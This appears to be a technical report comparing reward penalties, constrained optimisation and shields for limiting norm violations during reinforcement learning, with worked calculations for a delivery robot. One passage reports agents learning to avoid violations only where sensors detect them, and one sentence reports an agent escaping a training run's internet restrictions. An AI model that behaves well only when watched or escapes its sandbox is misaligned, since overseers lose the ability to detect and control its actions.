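# Norm violations during learning: reward penalties, constrained optimisation and shields compared

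## The problem: an agent that learns a task while a norm is in force

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, the reward, for the results. Engineers have applied it to board games, driving, manufacturing, finance and healthcare, and in most of these fields people expect more of the agent than completing the task. A robot that delivers parcels should reach the door quickly, but it should also keep off the flower bed. "Do not enter the flower bed" is a norm, meaning a rule about the agent's conduct that is separate from its task.

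An agent that starts without knowledge learns what its actions do by taking them, so it may break a norm many times before it learns to keep it. The number of violations depends largely on the encoding, which is the way the norm enters the learning system. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) sort the research on safe learning into three categories: changing the reward, adding a constraint on a second quantity, and blocking unsafe actions while the agent runs. Estimating violations under any of these requires a fairly exact picture of how the agent learns and of what counts as a violation.

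### How the agent learns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives a reward $r(s,a)$. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the model with a drone that carries a package across a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings. The state is the drone's current cell, and the actions are moves north, east, south and west. If the drone flies north from cell 4A, it arrives in cell 4B with probability $p$, but with probability $1-p$ a southwest wind carries it diagonally into cell 5B, where it hits a building. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the drone's earlier path.

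A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state until the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time. Over many episodes the agent adjusts its policy so as to maximise the expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

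A designer who knew $P$ and $r$ could in principle compute the best policy without any trials. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts out knowing neither. A common procedure keeps a running estimate of the return for each action in each state and revises it after every trial. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate (exploitation), but occasionally takes another at random (exploration). It has to explore because it has no evidence for its estimate of an action it has never taken. That action may be far better than its initial estimate, or it may fly the drone into a wall. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) observe in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that state-of-the-art algorithms let agents explore without restriction, and that such agents will inevitably select some potentially harmful actions.

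Even an agent with enough experience to predict exactly which actions break the norm will take them if they increase its return $J$, because $J$ contains no term for the norm. In *NormGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents face an unstated norm and can observe public sanctions as clues to it, two neural-network agents were trained without penalties for norm violations or collisions. On the layout they had practised on, they completed the task in 100.0% and 98.3% of episodes, but completed it while keeping the norm in only 6.7% and 8.7%. More training on the task alone would not have closed this gap, though its size is specific to the benchmark because it depends on how often the most rewarding way to the goal breaks the norm.

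### Turning a norm into something a machine can check

A program cannot count violations of an English sentence, so the designer has to translate the norm first. The simplest translation is a label. A labelling function attaches to each state the set of statements that are true in it, for instance "on the bed", and a violation occurs at every step at which the forbidden label appears. Labels can also sit on actions: a norm against sounding the horn at night concerns what the robot does, wherever it stands. Either way the result is a function with two values,

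$$c(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if action } a \text{ in state } s \text{ breaks the norm,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) call $c$ a cost function in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* and also let it take other values, such as a measure of damage.

The cost is a separate signal from the reward. Keeping the two separate is useful even where the encoding later merges them, because a designer who has only the merged figure cannot tell a slow but compliant delivery from a fast one across the flower bed. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent, developed by Neufeld, that keeps them separate throughout. When the agent enters a state, a program checks the state's labels against the norms in force and returns the number of violations alongside the reward. The agent maintains separate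 estimates of the reward and the violations it can expect from each action.

The unit used to count violations also needs to be stated. A robot that stands on the bed for five time steps has committed five violations if the unit is the step, but one if it is the episode. The two counts are the same in some experiments, such as those in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026), because an episode ends as soon as the agent breaks a rule. In other experiments they can differ by a large factor, so comparing papers that use different units is of little use.

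Some norms concern the order of events, so no single state shows whether the agent has kept them. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, contrast two rules for a water system. Checking "The level of the tank should never fall below 1 litre" requires only the current level, while checking "Whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds" requires some memory of the past. A small automaton, a machine with a handful of internal states, can supply that memory. Suppose a sensor reads the valve once a second and three open readings in a row count as three seconds. The automaton then needs five internal states: closed, open for one reading, open for two, open for three or more, and violated. Starting from "closed", each open reading moves it to the next state, until it reaches "open for three or more". A closed reading returns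 it to "closed" if the valve has been open for at least three readings, but moves it to "violated" if the valve has been open for only one or two. On the sequence closed, open, open, closed, the automaton enters "violated" at the fourth reading.

That sequence is a bad prefix. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call a finite sequence of labels $u$ a bad prefix for a norm $\varphi$ if every continuation of $u$ breaks $\varphi$. A norm is a safety property if every infinite sequence that breaks it begins with a bad prefix, so every violation is beyond repair after a finite number of steps. For every safety property written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "until", some finite automaton accepts exactly the bad prefixes. The designer runs this automaton next to the environment and treats each pair $(s,q)$, where $q$ is the automaton's internal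 state, as one enlarged state. The temporal norm then becomes a label again, now on pairs. This makes the problem larger, with up to five times as many states for the valve.

An automaton of this kind stays in the "violated" state once it enters it. It shows whether an episode broke the norm, and at which step, but not how often. To count repeated breaches, a designer has to add a rule for resetting the automaton.

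Some requirements have no bad prefixes. "The drone must eventually reach its destination" is one, because the drone might still arrive after any finite delay. Könighofer and colleagues point out that adding a deadline, such as "within 30 minutes", makes it a safety property, because it then fails at a definite moment. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) finds temporal logic ideal for straightforward safety constraints but less suited to legal or ethical norms, which often come as systems with rules on what counts as what and conflicts between obligations. People can translate such a system into formulas by hand, but they may make mistakes. A violation count only covers breaches of the translated norm, so if the translation is faulty, an agent with a perfect score may still have breached the original.

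The norm may also come from someone other than the agent's designer. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, study an authority that imposes temporal rules on an agent somebody else has built. The agent and the authority perceive the world through different sets of features. For example, a robot might navigate by coordinates while the authority's rule refers to flower beds. The researchers show that under general circumstances the agent can still learn to conform to the rules as much as possible. This result doesn't guarantee full compliance, even after learning, and it sets no limit on violations during learning.

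### The three encodings

With the cost $c$ in hand, each encoding fits in one formula. A reward penalty changes the reward:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a).$$

The designer sets a fixed penalty $\lambda$, which the system subtracts from the reward whenever it registers a violation. The agent then maximises the return from the resulting reward $r'$ as it would with any other reward. It can still violate the norm at any step, but doing so brings less reward.

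Constrained optimisation leaves the reward as it is and restricts the set of acceptable policies:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

The designer chooses the cost limit $d$, the expected amount of violation that the constraint permits. Many algorithms try to meet this limit by adjusting a multiplier, also written $\lambda$, that sets how heavily violations are penalised. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it.

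A shield restricts the actions themselves:

$$a_t \in \{\, a : p(s_t, a) \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Here $p(s,a)$ is the predicted probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to a violation. The shield removes or replaces every action for which $p(s,a)$ exceeds the safety threshold $\varepsilon$. The prediction comes from a safety model, which represents the part of the environment's dynamics relevant to violations.

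The first two formulas are closely related. Kushwaha and colleagues show that, for any fixed value of the multiplier, the best policy is the one that is best for the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$. The designer sets the size of the penalty in one formula and the tolerated amount of violation in the other. When the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, a violation late in the episode adds less to $J_c$ than an early one, so $J_c$ is a count of violations only when $\gamma = 1$.

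The constraint limits only an expectation, so it allows bad episodes as long as other episodes make up for them. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish it from an instantaneous constraint, which must hold at every time step. Their example is the torque limit of a robot arm, since exceeding it even once can irreversibly damage the hardware. A shield resembles an instantaneous constraint because it works step by step, but how closely depends on the threshold and the quality of the model.

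### Violations during learning and violations of the finished policy

The constraint $J_c(\pi) \le d$ is a condition on one policy. An agent that learns for $K$ episodes acts on a whole series of policies, $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_K$, and only the last of them is the finished product. Cumulative violations are the total over the entire series,

$$V_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_t c\big(s_t^{k}, a_t^{k}\big),$$

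where the superscript $k$ marks the episode. The finished policy has a violation rate of its own, which an evaluator measures afterwards with learning switched off. A low rate at the end is compatible with an enormous $V_K$.

*MC-CPO* (2026) presents a constrained learning method for tutoring systems whose reward measures the learner's engagement. In its experiment, an agent trained without the constraints settled on a policy with a return of 0.999, close to the maximum, and violated them in nearly every episode. A variant with a filter that worked only during evaluation behaved identically in training. Such a filter cannot prevent violations during learning, however well it performs afterwards. The constrained method kept the violation rate near zero after an initial phase but ended with a return of 0.600, so compliance reduced the reward.

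Published results often emphasise the finished policy. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) train agents on simulated robots for 500 million time steps and call the final policy safe if its average cost over 128 evaluation episodes is below 25. They report violations during training in an appendix, but "safe" in their main comparison describes only the final policy. Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning more strictly, requiring the agent to satisfy the specification during both learning and execution. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that standard algorithms guarantee safety in neither phase, and that the common constrained methods, despite their empirical success, generally do not guarantee that the constraints hold throughout learning.

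Whether $V_K$ matters depends on where the agent learns. In a sealed simulator a collision only uses up some computing time, and *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that safety violations in simulation "are not problematic". Könighofer and colleagues note that visiting unsafe states may even help an agent to generalise and to understand its task, so a restrictive shield can slow learning. A designer who trains entirely in simulation and deploys a fixed policy can reasonably ignore cumulative violations and test the finished policy carefully.

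On real equipment or among people, the same violations can damage the robot or its surroundings, or injure someone. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected training outside simulation to become more common, because simulators have trouble reproducing complex matters such as human-AI interaction. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of practice environments for measuring progress on the problem, illustrates the aim with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Simulation also helps only as long as the agent cannot act outside it. In September 2026, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI reported a training run in which an agent got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service.

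In a third situation, the agent keeps learning after deployment. A delivery robot that adapts to a new neighbourhood every month never has a finished policy in the strict sense, so cumulative violations are the only record that matters for it.

### A delivery robot with three routes

We can compare the encodings on equal terms using a small example. In each episode, a delivery robot picks one of three routes to the same door. Route A follows the street. Route B crosses a flower bed and is the quickest. Route C runs along the narrow edge of the bed, where the robot sometimes slips.

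| Route | Reward | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| A, the street | 1.0 | 0 |
| B, across the flower bed | 1.5 | 1 |
| C, along the edge of the bed | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The norm is "do not enter the flower bed". Violations are counted per episode, so each delivery produces either one violation or none. On route C the reward is 1.3 whether or not the robot slips. Each episode has a single decision, so the return is the reward of the chosen route and the discount factor has no effect. The robot starts with no information about the rewards or the risk of slipping, and it can learn about a route only by taking it. A designer may know more, for instance from a map of the garden, and the encodings differ in how much of that knowledge they can use.

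The task and the norm conflict here, since the route with the highest reward always breaks the norm. Route C adds a case in which the robot can do everything as intended and still end up on the bed. If the robot takes route B $n_B$ times and route C $n_C$ times over 1,000 episodes, the expected number of violations is

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{1000}] = \mathbb{E}[n_B] + 0.1\,\mathbb{E}[n_C].$$

This report compares how large this number becomes when the designer writes the norm as a penalty of size $\lambda$, a constraint with cost limit $d$, or a shield with safety threshold $\varepsilon$.

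## Estimating violations under a reward penalty

Under a reward penalty, an agent learns the norm as it learns everything else, from the results of actions it has already taken. A designer can estimate the violations by following the learning process one update at a time.

### A single update

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the agent's running estimate of the return for action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, Q-learning, one of the most common algorithms, moves this estimate part of the way towards what has just happened:

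$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r(s,a) - \lambda\,c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the move. The term with the maximum is the return the agent expects from the next state. This term is zero for the delivery robot because it makes only one decision per episode.

Suppose that $\lambda = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and that the robot has made many trips along the edge of the bed (route C) without slipping. Its estimate for C is 1.3 and its estimate for the street (route A) is 1.0. Another clean trip gives $1.3 + 0.1\,(1.3 - 1.3) = 1.3$. The penalty has had no effect so far, because $c$ was zero on every trip. When the robot then slips, the reward is $1.3 - 4 = -2.7$ and the estimate for C drops to $1.3 + 0.1\,(-2.7 - 1.3) = 0.9$. A now has the higher estimate, so the robot switches to it, but only after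 a violation.

The system must also detect the slip. If the sensor in the bed misses it, $c$ is zero, the reward is 1.3, and the estimate does not change. A sensor that catches half of the slips has the same effect on the final policy as a penalty of half the size. In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue that, for AI agents in general, a reward can represent a norm only as a penalty that other rewards can outweigh, and that training applies this penalty only where something detects the violation. They compare such agents to drivers who slow down before a speed camera and speed up after it. A robot that could tell which parts of the bed have sensors might learn to avoid slips only there. Raising $\lambda$ would not change this, since the penalty on the unmonitored parts is zero for any $\lambda$.

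In longer tasks, a single violation may not be enough for the robot to learn which earlier step to avoid. Suppose the robot turns into an alley, takes two more steps, and then cannot avoid the bed. If it updates each estimate once per visit, the first violation lowers only the estimate for the last step. The second run lowers the estimate for the step before that, and the third lowers the estimate for the turn into the alley. By then the robot has entered the bed three times. Algorithms that store past steps and learn from them repeatedly can shorten this process, but they still need a first violation to learn from.

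### Where the violations come from

Some violations occur while the agent discovers which actions break the norm. Others occur later, when the agent explores at random and takes an action whose value it already estimates to be low. A third kind can occur even with perfect knowledge, when the penalty is so small that the best policy for the penalised reward breaks the norm.

The third source is the easiest to calculate. The penalised rewards of the three routes are 1.0 for A, $1.5 - \lambda$ for B and $1.3 - 0.1\lambda$ for C, so A becomes the best route only if $\lambda$ exceeds 3. The values are 1.0, 0.5 and 1.2 when $\lambda = 1$, so the robot settles on C and breaks the norm about 100 times in 1,000 episodes, however long it trains. A penalty of 1 is too small because the robot incurs it on only one trip in ten on route C, although a designer might have thought it ample because crossing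 the bed gains the robot only 0.5 over the street.

For the second source, let $\eta$ be the share of episodes in which the robot picks a route at random, with equal probability for each. A random choice leads to a violation with probability $(0 + 1 + 0.1)/3 \approx 0.37$. If $p$ is the violation probability of the route the robot has settled on, the expected number of violations in $N$ episodes after learning is

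$$N\,\big[(1-\eta)\,p + 0.37\,\eta\big].$$

| Penalty λ | Route after learning | Violations per 1,000 episodes, no exploration | Violations per 1,000 episodes, 10% exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.22 | B | 1,000 | 937 |
| between 0.22 and 3 | C | 100 | 127 |
| above 3 | A | 0 | 37 |

The 37 violations in the last row are an exploration floor, which does not depend on $\lambda$ because a random choice ignores the estimates. The designer can lower the floor by reducing exploration over time. If the robot explores with probability $1/k$ in episode $k$, it makes only about 7.5 random choices in 1,000 episodes, which cause fewer than three violations. But it then tries each route at random only two or three times, so it may not correct a wrong early estimate for a long time.

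Agents also commit violations while learning which actions are penalised, which adds to these numbers. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders and colleagues trained agents on video games with a human overseer who identified catastrophic actions. The overseer blocked these actions in the main method, while the comparison method only penalised them very heavily. The researchers note that the comparison method cannot reach zero catastrophes, because the agent has to try catastrophic actions to learn that they have negative reward. The same limit applies to any learner that starts without knowledge of the danger.

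Even with an infinite penalty, an agent has to learn to avoid each unsafe branch separately. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, tested this on small decision trees in which one or more tempting paths led through unsafe states. They gave one agent a reward of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. A second agent knew the unsafe actions in advance and left them out of its updates. The second agent needed 25% fewer samples than the first to find the best policy when there was one tempting path, and up to 90% fewer when there were ten.

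In larger problems, many violations can remain after training. Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, trained neural networks to move the seven joints of a simulated industrial robot as fast as possible within position and velocity limits. When a violation set the reward to zero, 41.5% to 52.7% of the trajectories still broke a limit after training had converged, depending on how often the network made decisions. The penalty was probably too small, since the robot lost at most the reward it would otherwise have earned at that moment. When the reward instead began to fall at half of the limit, the share dropped to between 1.2% and 8.0%, but the robot also moved more slowly.

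In *RLVP* (2026), a penalty for destructive commands reduced the violations of language-model agents from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. At that rate, 1,000 episodes would still produce about 660 violations.

### How large a penalty, and how many trials

The designer can choose a penalty above the threshold of 3, but a value just above it makes learning slow. Routes A and C then have almost the same penalised reward, and the robot needs many trips to tell them apart. On each trip along C the penalised reward has mean $1.3 - 0.1\lambda$ and standard deviation $\lambda\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.3\lambda$. After $n$ trips the standard error of the average is $0.3\lambda/\sqrt{n}$. If the robot is to separate the routes at two standard errors, the gap between them must be at least twice that:

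$$0.1\,(\lambda - 3) \ge \frac{2 \times 0.3\,\lambda}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{36\,\lambda^2}{(\lambda-3)^2}.$$

One trip in ten ends in a violation, so the expected number of violations is $n/10$.

| Penalty λ | Gap between A and C | Trips on C | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 576 | 58 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 144 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 73 | 7 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 44 | 4 |

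Beyond this the gains are small. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, $n$ approaches 36 trips, with 3.6 violations. A larger penalty increases the effect of each violation on learning, but the robot still has to commit violations to learn from the penalty.

These figures rest on a normal approximation, which is poor when the expected number of slips is as low as four. They also measure the evidence needed for a reliable comparison, not the time a particular robot stays on C. At $\lambda = 30$, a single slip in fewer than 100 trips puts C's average below 1.0, so a robot that goes by averages will usually leave C after its first slip, on about the tenth trip. In about 1% of cases it will make 44 trips without slipping and still rank C first. At $\lambda = 4$ the outcome depends more on luck. An early slip may make the robot leave C, but a few clean trips during exploration can bring it back, and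 it may switch back and forth several times.

The thresholds were easy to find here because the table lists every reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats a more general case. It turns each unsafe state into a trap in which the agent receives $-C$ at every step from then on, and assumes that a wrong action leads to such a state within $H$ steps. If ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, a wrong action can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps before the penalties begin, while a safe action earns at least $r_{\min}$ forever. Comparing the two sums shows that every safe action ranks above every unsafe one if

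$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the right-hand side is about 0.11 when $H = 10$ and about 1.73 when $H = 100$. The longer the delay between the mistake and its consequence, the larger the penalty has to be. The result applies to the optimal policy in an environment without chance, so it does not cover violations during learning or the random slips on route C. *ROSARL* (2023) finds that the smallest penalty that produces safe policies depends on the size of the environment, among other things. A value of $\lambda$ that worked in one environment may therefore fail in another.

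### The price of a large penalty

The main drawback of a very large penalty is that the agent may stop doing its task. *NormGym* also reports training its two networks with penalties of 20 points for a norm violation and 5 for a collision. Task success, nearly perfect without penalties, fell to 10.7% for one network and 16.0% for the other. The share of episodes in which the agent both finished and kept the norm rose only to 8.0% and 12.7%, so roughly three quarters of the finished episodes complied. The agent lost only 0.1 points per step, so it could stand still for 200 steps before losing as much as it would from one violation. The experiment changed both penalties together, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the norm penalty.

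*Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes how such caution can arise. A penalty that is large relative to the reward can make the agent's policy unnecessarily conservative early in training, which slows its exploration. In one of the paper's tests, a simulated running robot lost points for jerking a joint back and forth. As the researchers raised the penalty in steps, violations per episode fell from 80.6 to 16.7. The return rose from 1,459 to 2,524 at first, evidently because the norm helped the robot run well, but dropped to 639 at the highest penalty.

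When a task conflicts with a norm, obeying the norm reduces the agent's reward, and designers should not blame the penalty for this loss. Only the loss beyond it counts as timidity. The delivery robot gives up a third of its reward when it moves from B to A, whatever method makes it do so. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026), agents kept about 84% of the unconstrained return when violations were near zero, and this figure was roughly the same for all the methods tested.

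Large penalties also make the value estimates unstable. At $\lambda = 30$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, one slip moves the robot's estimate for C from 1.3 to −1.7, although the original rewards of the three routes differ by at most 0.5. If the estimates are stored in a table, the jump affects only one entry. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so the jump can also distort the estimates for nearby places, such as the street beside the bed. Kalweit and colleagues warn that an infinite penalty can be infeasible with such networks because it increases the variance of the reward.

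The designer has to search for a value in between. Kalweit and colleagues did this for a simulated car that had to drive close to a desired speed, keep right and avoid frequent lane changes. They sampled 50 combinations of penalty weights at random and trained an agent with each one ten times. The resulting agents were either fast with many violations or slow with few, and some learned only to drive straight ahead. A second set of 50, with the penalties in the network's training objective instead of the reward, showed the same pattern. All the agents learned from a fixed batch of 500,000 recorded steps, so the violation counts describe finished policies, and the search caused no additional violations.

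If the penalty is tuned on a real robot, the estimate should include violations from the runs with weights that the designer rejected. For example, if the owner of the delivery robot tried penalty weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 for 1,000 episodes each, with 10% exploration, we would expect about 1,100 violations based on the table above, not counting those from discovery.

### Potential-based shaping

Engineers often add rewards for a different purpose, to guide the agent towards its goal. This practice, reward shaping, can go wrong if the agent finds a way to collect the extra rewards without doing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form that is safe in this respect. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state and adds

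$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these terms collapses to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, since each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the final state has potential zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

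This property is the wrong one for a norm that conflicts with the task. Suppose the bed is a separate state on route B with potential −4, every other state has potential 0, and $\alpha = \gamma = 1$. The robot has already learned that A is worth 1.0, and its other estimates start at zero. On its first trip across the bed, it receives −4 on entering, so its estimate for choosing B falls to −4. On leaving, it receives the 4 back along with the delivery reward, so its estimate for walking on from the bed rises to 5.5. The robot then prefers the street until exploration sends it across the bed again. This time, the update for choosing B includes the later estimate and gives $-4 + 5.5 = 1.5$. B's estimate is now higher than A's, so the robot crosses the bed on every delivery from then on.

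An ordinary penalty of 4 works because it has no such refund. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may change the optimal policy, which is what the designer wants here.

Shaping can still affect how many violations occur during learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial estimates come from the potential. The potential is therefore an initial guess that experience gradually corrects. Quint and colleagues combine shaping with a real penalty for violating norms about the order of events. Their agent loses a little reward as it gets closer to a violation and regains it if it retreats, but the penalty for an actual violation remains. This lets the agent learn from near misses as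 well as violations.

A potential that is a poor first guess can do harm during learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that the theorem concerns the optimal policy, not the speed of learning, and that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) adds that the agent may still enter dangerous states while it learns, even if the optimum is unchanged. In one experiment in *RECREG* (2026), automatically generated potentials destabilised a Q-learning agent so badly that it ended up with the safest possible policy and no reward, although in theory they should not have changed its optimum.

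### Forgetting rare violations

So far we have assumed that the robot keeps what it learned. In a table of estimates, the entry for C doesn't change until the robot takes C again, but a neural network's estimate for C may change before then. Each training step adjusts parameters that many states share, and the network usually trains on a buffer of recent experience. As the robot gets better at avoiding violations, the buffer contains fewer examples of them.

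Suppose that the delivery robot has settled on the street, explores in 1% of episodes and stores the last 1,000 episodes. The buffer then holds about three trips along C and, on average, a third of a slip. About 72% of the time it holds no slips, so every stored trip along C has a reward of 1.3, and training on these trips can push the estimate for C back above 1.0. The robot then returns to C, slips, learns to avoid it again and eventually forgets again. This cycle would add violations long after learning seemed complete, and the formula for the exploration floor does not include them.

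Lipton and colleagues proposed an early remedy in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). Whenever the agent reaches a catastrophe, their algorithm stores the last few states before it in a separate danger buffer, so that ordinary experience does not displace them. A second network, the fear model, learns from these examples to recognise states that come shortly before a catastrophe. The algorithm subtracts the fear model's output, multiplied by a fear factor, from each Q-learning target. The factor starts near zero and grows over a set number of steps. Because the fear model needs examples of catastrophes to learn from, the method can reduce repeated catastrophes but cannot prevent the first ones.

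*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) develops the idea further with a memory of earlier encounters, from which the agent estimates its fear. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) finds that current safe learning methods still tend to forget heavily when conditions change. It also tests a method that protects the network parameters associated with safe behaviour. In one set of tasks, this method earned the highest reward but did not effectively prevent violations, while a variant that penalised violations had the lowest cost but a lower reward. A violation count from a robot's first few weeks may therefore be too optimistic if the robot keeps learning after deployment.

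### Keeping the penalty out of the reward

Alcaraz's thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, advises against subtracting violations from the reward, because no fixed penalty is certain to outweigh rewards that have no upper limit. His system, π-NoCCHIO, has a judge that decides after each action whether the agent has broken a norm. The judge contains models of several stakeholders, who may disagree about exceptions. For example, a norm forbids stopping on the road, a taxi company argues that taxis are exempt, and the police reply that the exemption doesn't apply if there is a parking space nearby. If the norm still applies after these arguments and the agent has broken it, the judge returns −1.

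This signal feeds a separate estimate of future violations, as in Neufeld's earlier agent. π-NoCCHIO first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then takes the one with the highest expected reward. The delivery robot would choose A under this rule, however rewarding B and C were, and the designer would not need to find a value for $\lambda$. Baum and colleagues accept that this strict ordering prevents a large gain from outweighing the norm, but they point out that it still depends on violations being detected.

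A variant of π-NoCCHIO allows a tolerance, which reintroduces the trade-off. In one test, a simulated taxi with a tolerance of one violation took a shortcut across the pavement, while the strict version stayed off it. With a tolerance of 0.2 expected violations, the delivery robot would go back to C, with 100 violations per 1,000 episodes.

Neither version avoids discovery or exploration. The main experiments ran for 2,000,000 steps on a small grid, and the probability of a random action never fell below 10%. The thesis plots violations during training, and the curves drop quickly. In a separate run without exploration, the agent reached the best possible reward in one environment without a violation. At least 200,000 of the actions in the main experiments were random, and half of the available actions exceeded the speed limit, so random exploration alone would have produced roughly 100,000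 speeding violations, apart from the times when an exception applied.

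## Estimating violations under constrained optimisation

Under constrained optimisation, the designer sets the cost limit $d$, and an algorithm searches for the λ that achieves it. The agent may exceed the limit during this search, and in the simplest version of the method we can calculate by how much.

### From the constraint to the multiplier

The derivation starts from the Lagrangian, a function that combines the reward and the constraint:

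$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to minimise $L$. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can lower $L$ without bound by raising λ. If the policy respects the limit, the lowest value the opponent can reach is $J(\pi)$, by reducing the second term to zero. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best policy within the limit.

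Algorithms take the two steps in the opposite order. They find the best policy for a given λ, which defines a function $g(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$, and then look for the λ that minimises $g$. For the delivery robot with $d = 0.05$,

$$g(\lambda) = \max\,(1.0,\; 1.5-\lambda,\; 1.3-0.1\lambda) + 0.05\,\lambda.$$

This function falls until $\lambda = 3$ and then rises. Its minimum, 1.15, is the average reward of a robot that chooses between the street (A) and the edge of the bed (C) with equal probability. This robot breaks the norm in 5% of episodes, and no other policy within the limit has a higher average reward.

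As Kushwaha and colleagues show, the slope of $g$ is $d - J_c$, where $J_c$ is the expected violation of the best policy for the current λ. Moving λ downhill in small steps gives the update

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(v_k - d)\big).$$

Here $v_k$ is the violation measured in episode $k$, and η, which stood for the share of random choices in the previous section, is now the step size. The floor at zero prevents a negative λ, which would reward the robot for violations. A dual method finds the best policy for each λ before changing λ. A primal-dual method changes the policy and λ together in small steps, which takes less computing.

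### How much the robot exceeds the limit

As long as λ stays above zero, we can add up the updates from $K$ episodes and get

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (v_k - d) = \frac{\lambda_{K+1} - \lambda_1}{\eta}.$$

The accumulated excess over the limit equals the rise in λ divided by the step size. If λ hits the floor along the way, the excess is at most this large. Cumulative violations therefore obey

$$V_K \le dK + \frac{\lambda_{K+1} - \lambda_1}{\eta},$$

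so a designer who can guess the final λ can estimate the violations in advance. The formula requires that $v_k$ includes every violation and that λ has no upper limit. Many algorithms cap λ, and once λ reaches the cap, further violations leave no trace in it.

Suppose the robot already knows the average reward and violation rate of each route, always takes the route with the highest penalised reward, and starts with $\lambda = 0$ and $\eta = 0.1$. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $v_k$ be the average violation rate of the chosen route, so a trip along C counts as 0.1 violations.

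With $d = 0$, the robot crosses the bed (B) three times, which raises λ to 0.3. B is the best route only while λ is below 0.22, so the robot then switches to C. Each trip by C adds 0.01 to λ, so after 270 of these trips λ reaches 3 and A becomes as good as C. By then we expect 3 + 27 = 30 violations, which matches 3/0.1. If the robot chooses A when the two routes tie, it commits no more violations.

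In practice $v_k$ is 1 if the robot slips and 0 otherwise. This makes the number of trips uncertain but not the number of violations, because each violation raises λ by 0.1 and a trip without one leaves λ unchanged. A robot that knew the table and had a fixed penalty of 4 would have taken the street from the start. The 30 violations occur while the robot is finding a λ that a designer with the same table could have calculated in advance.

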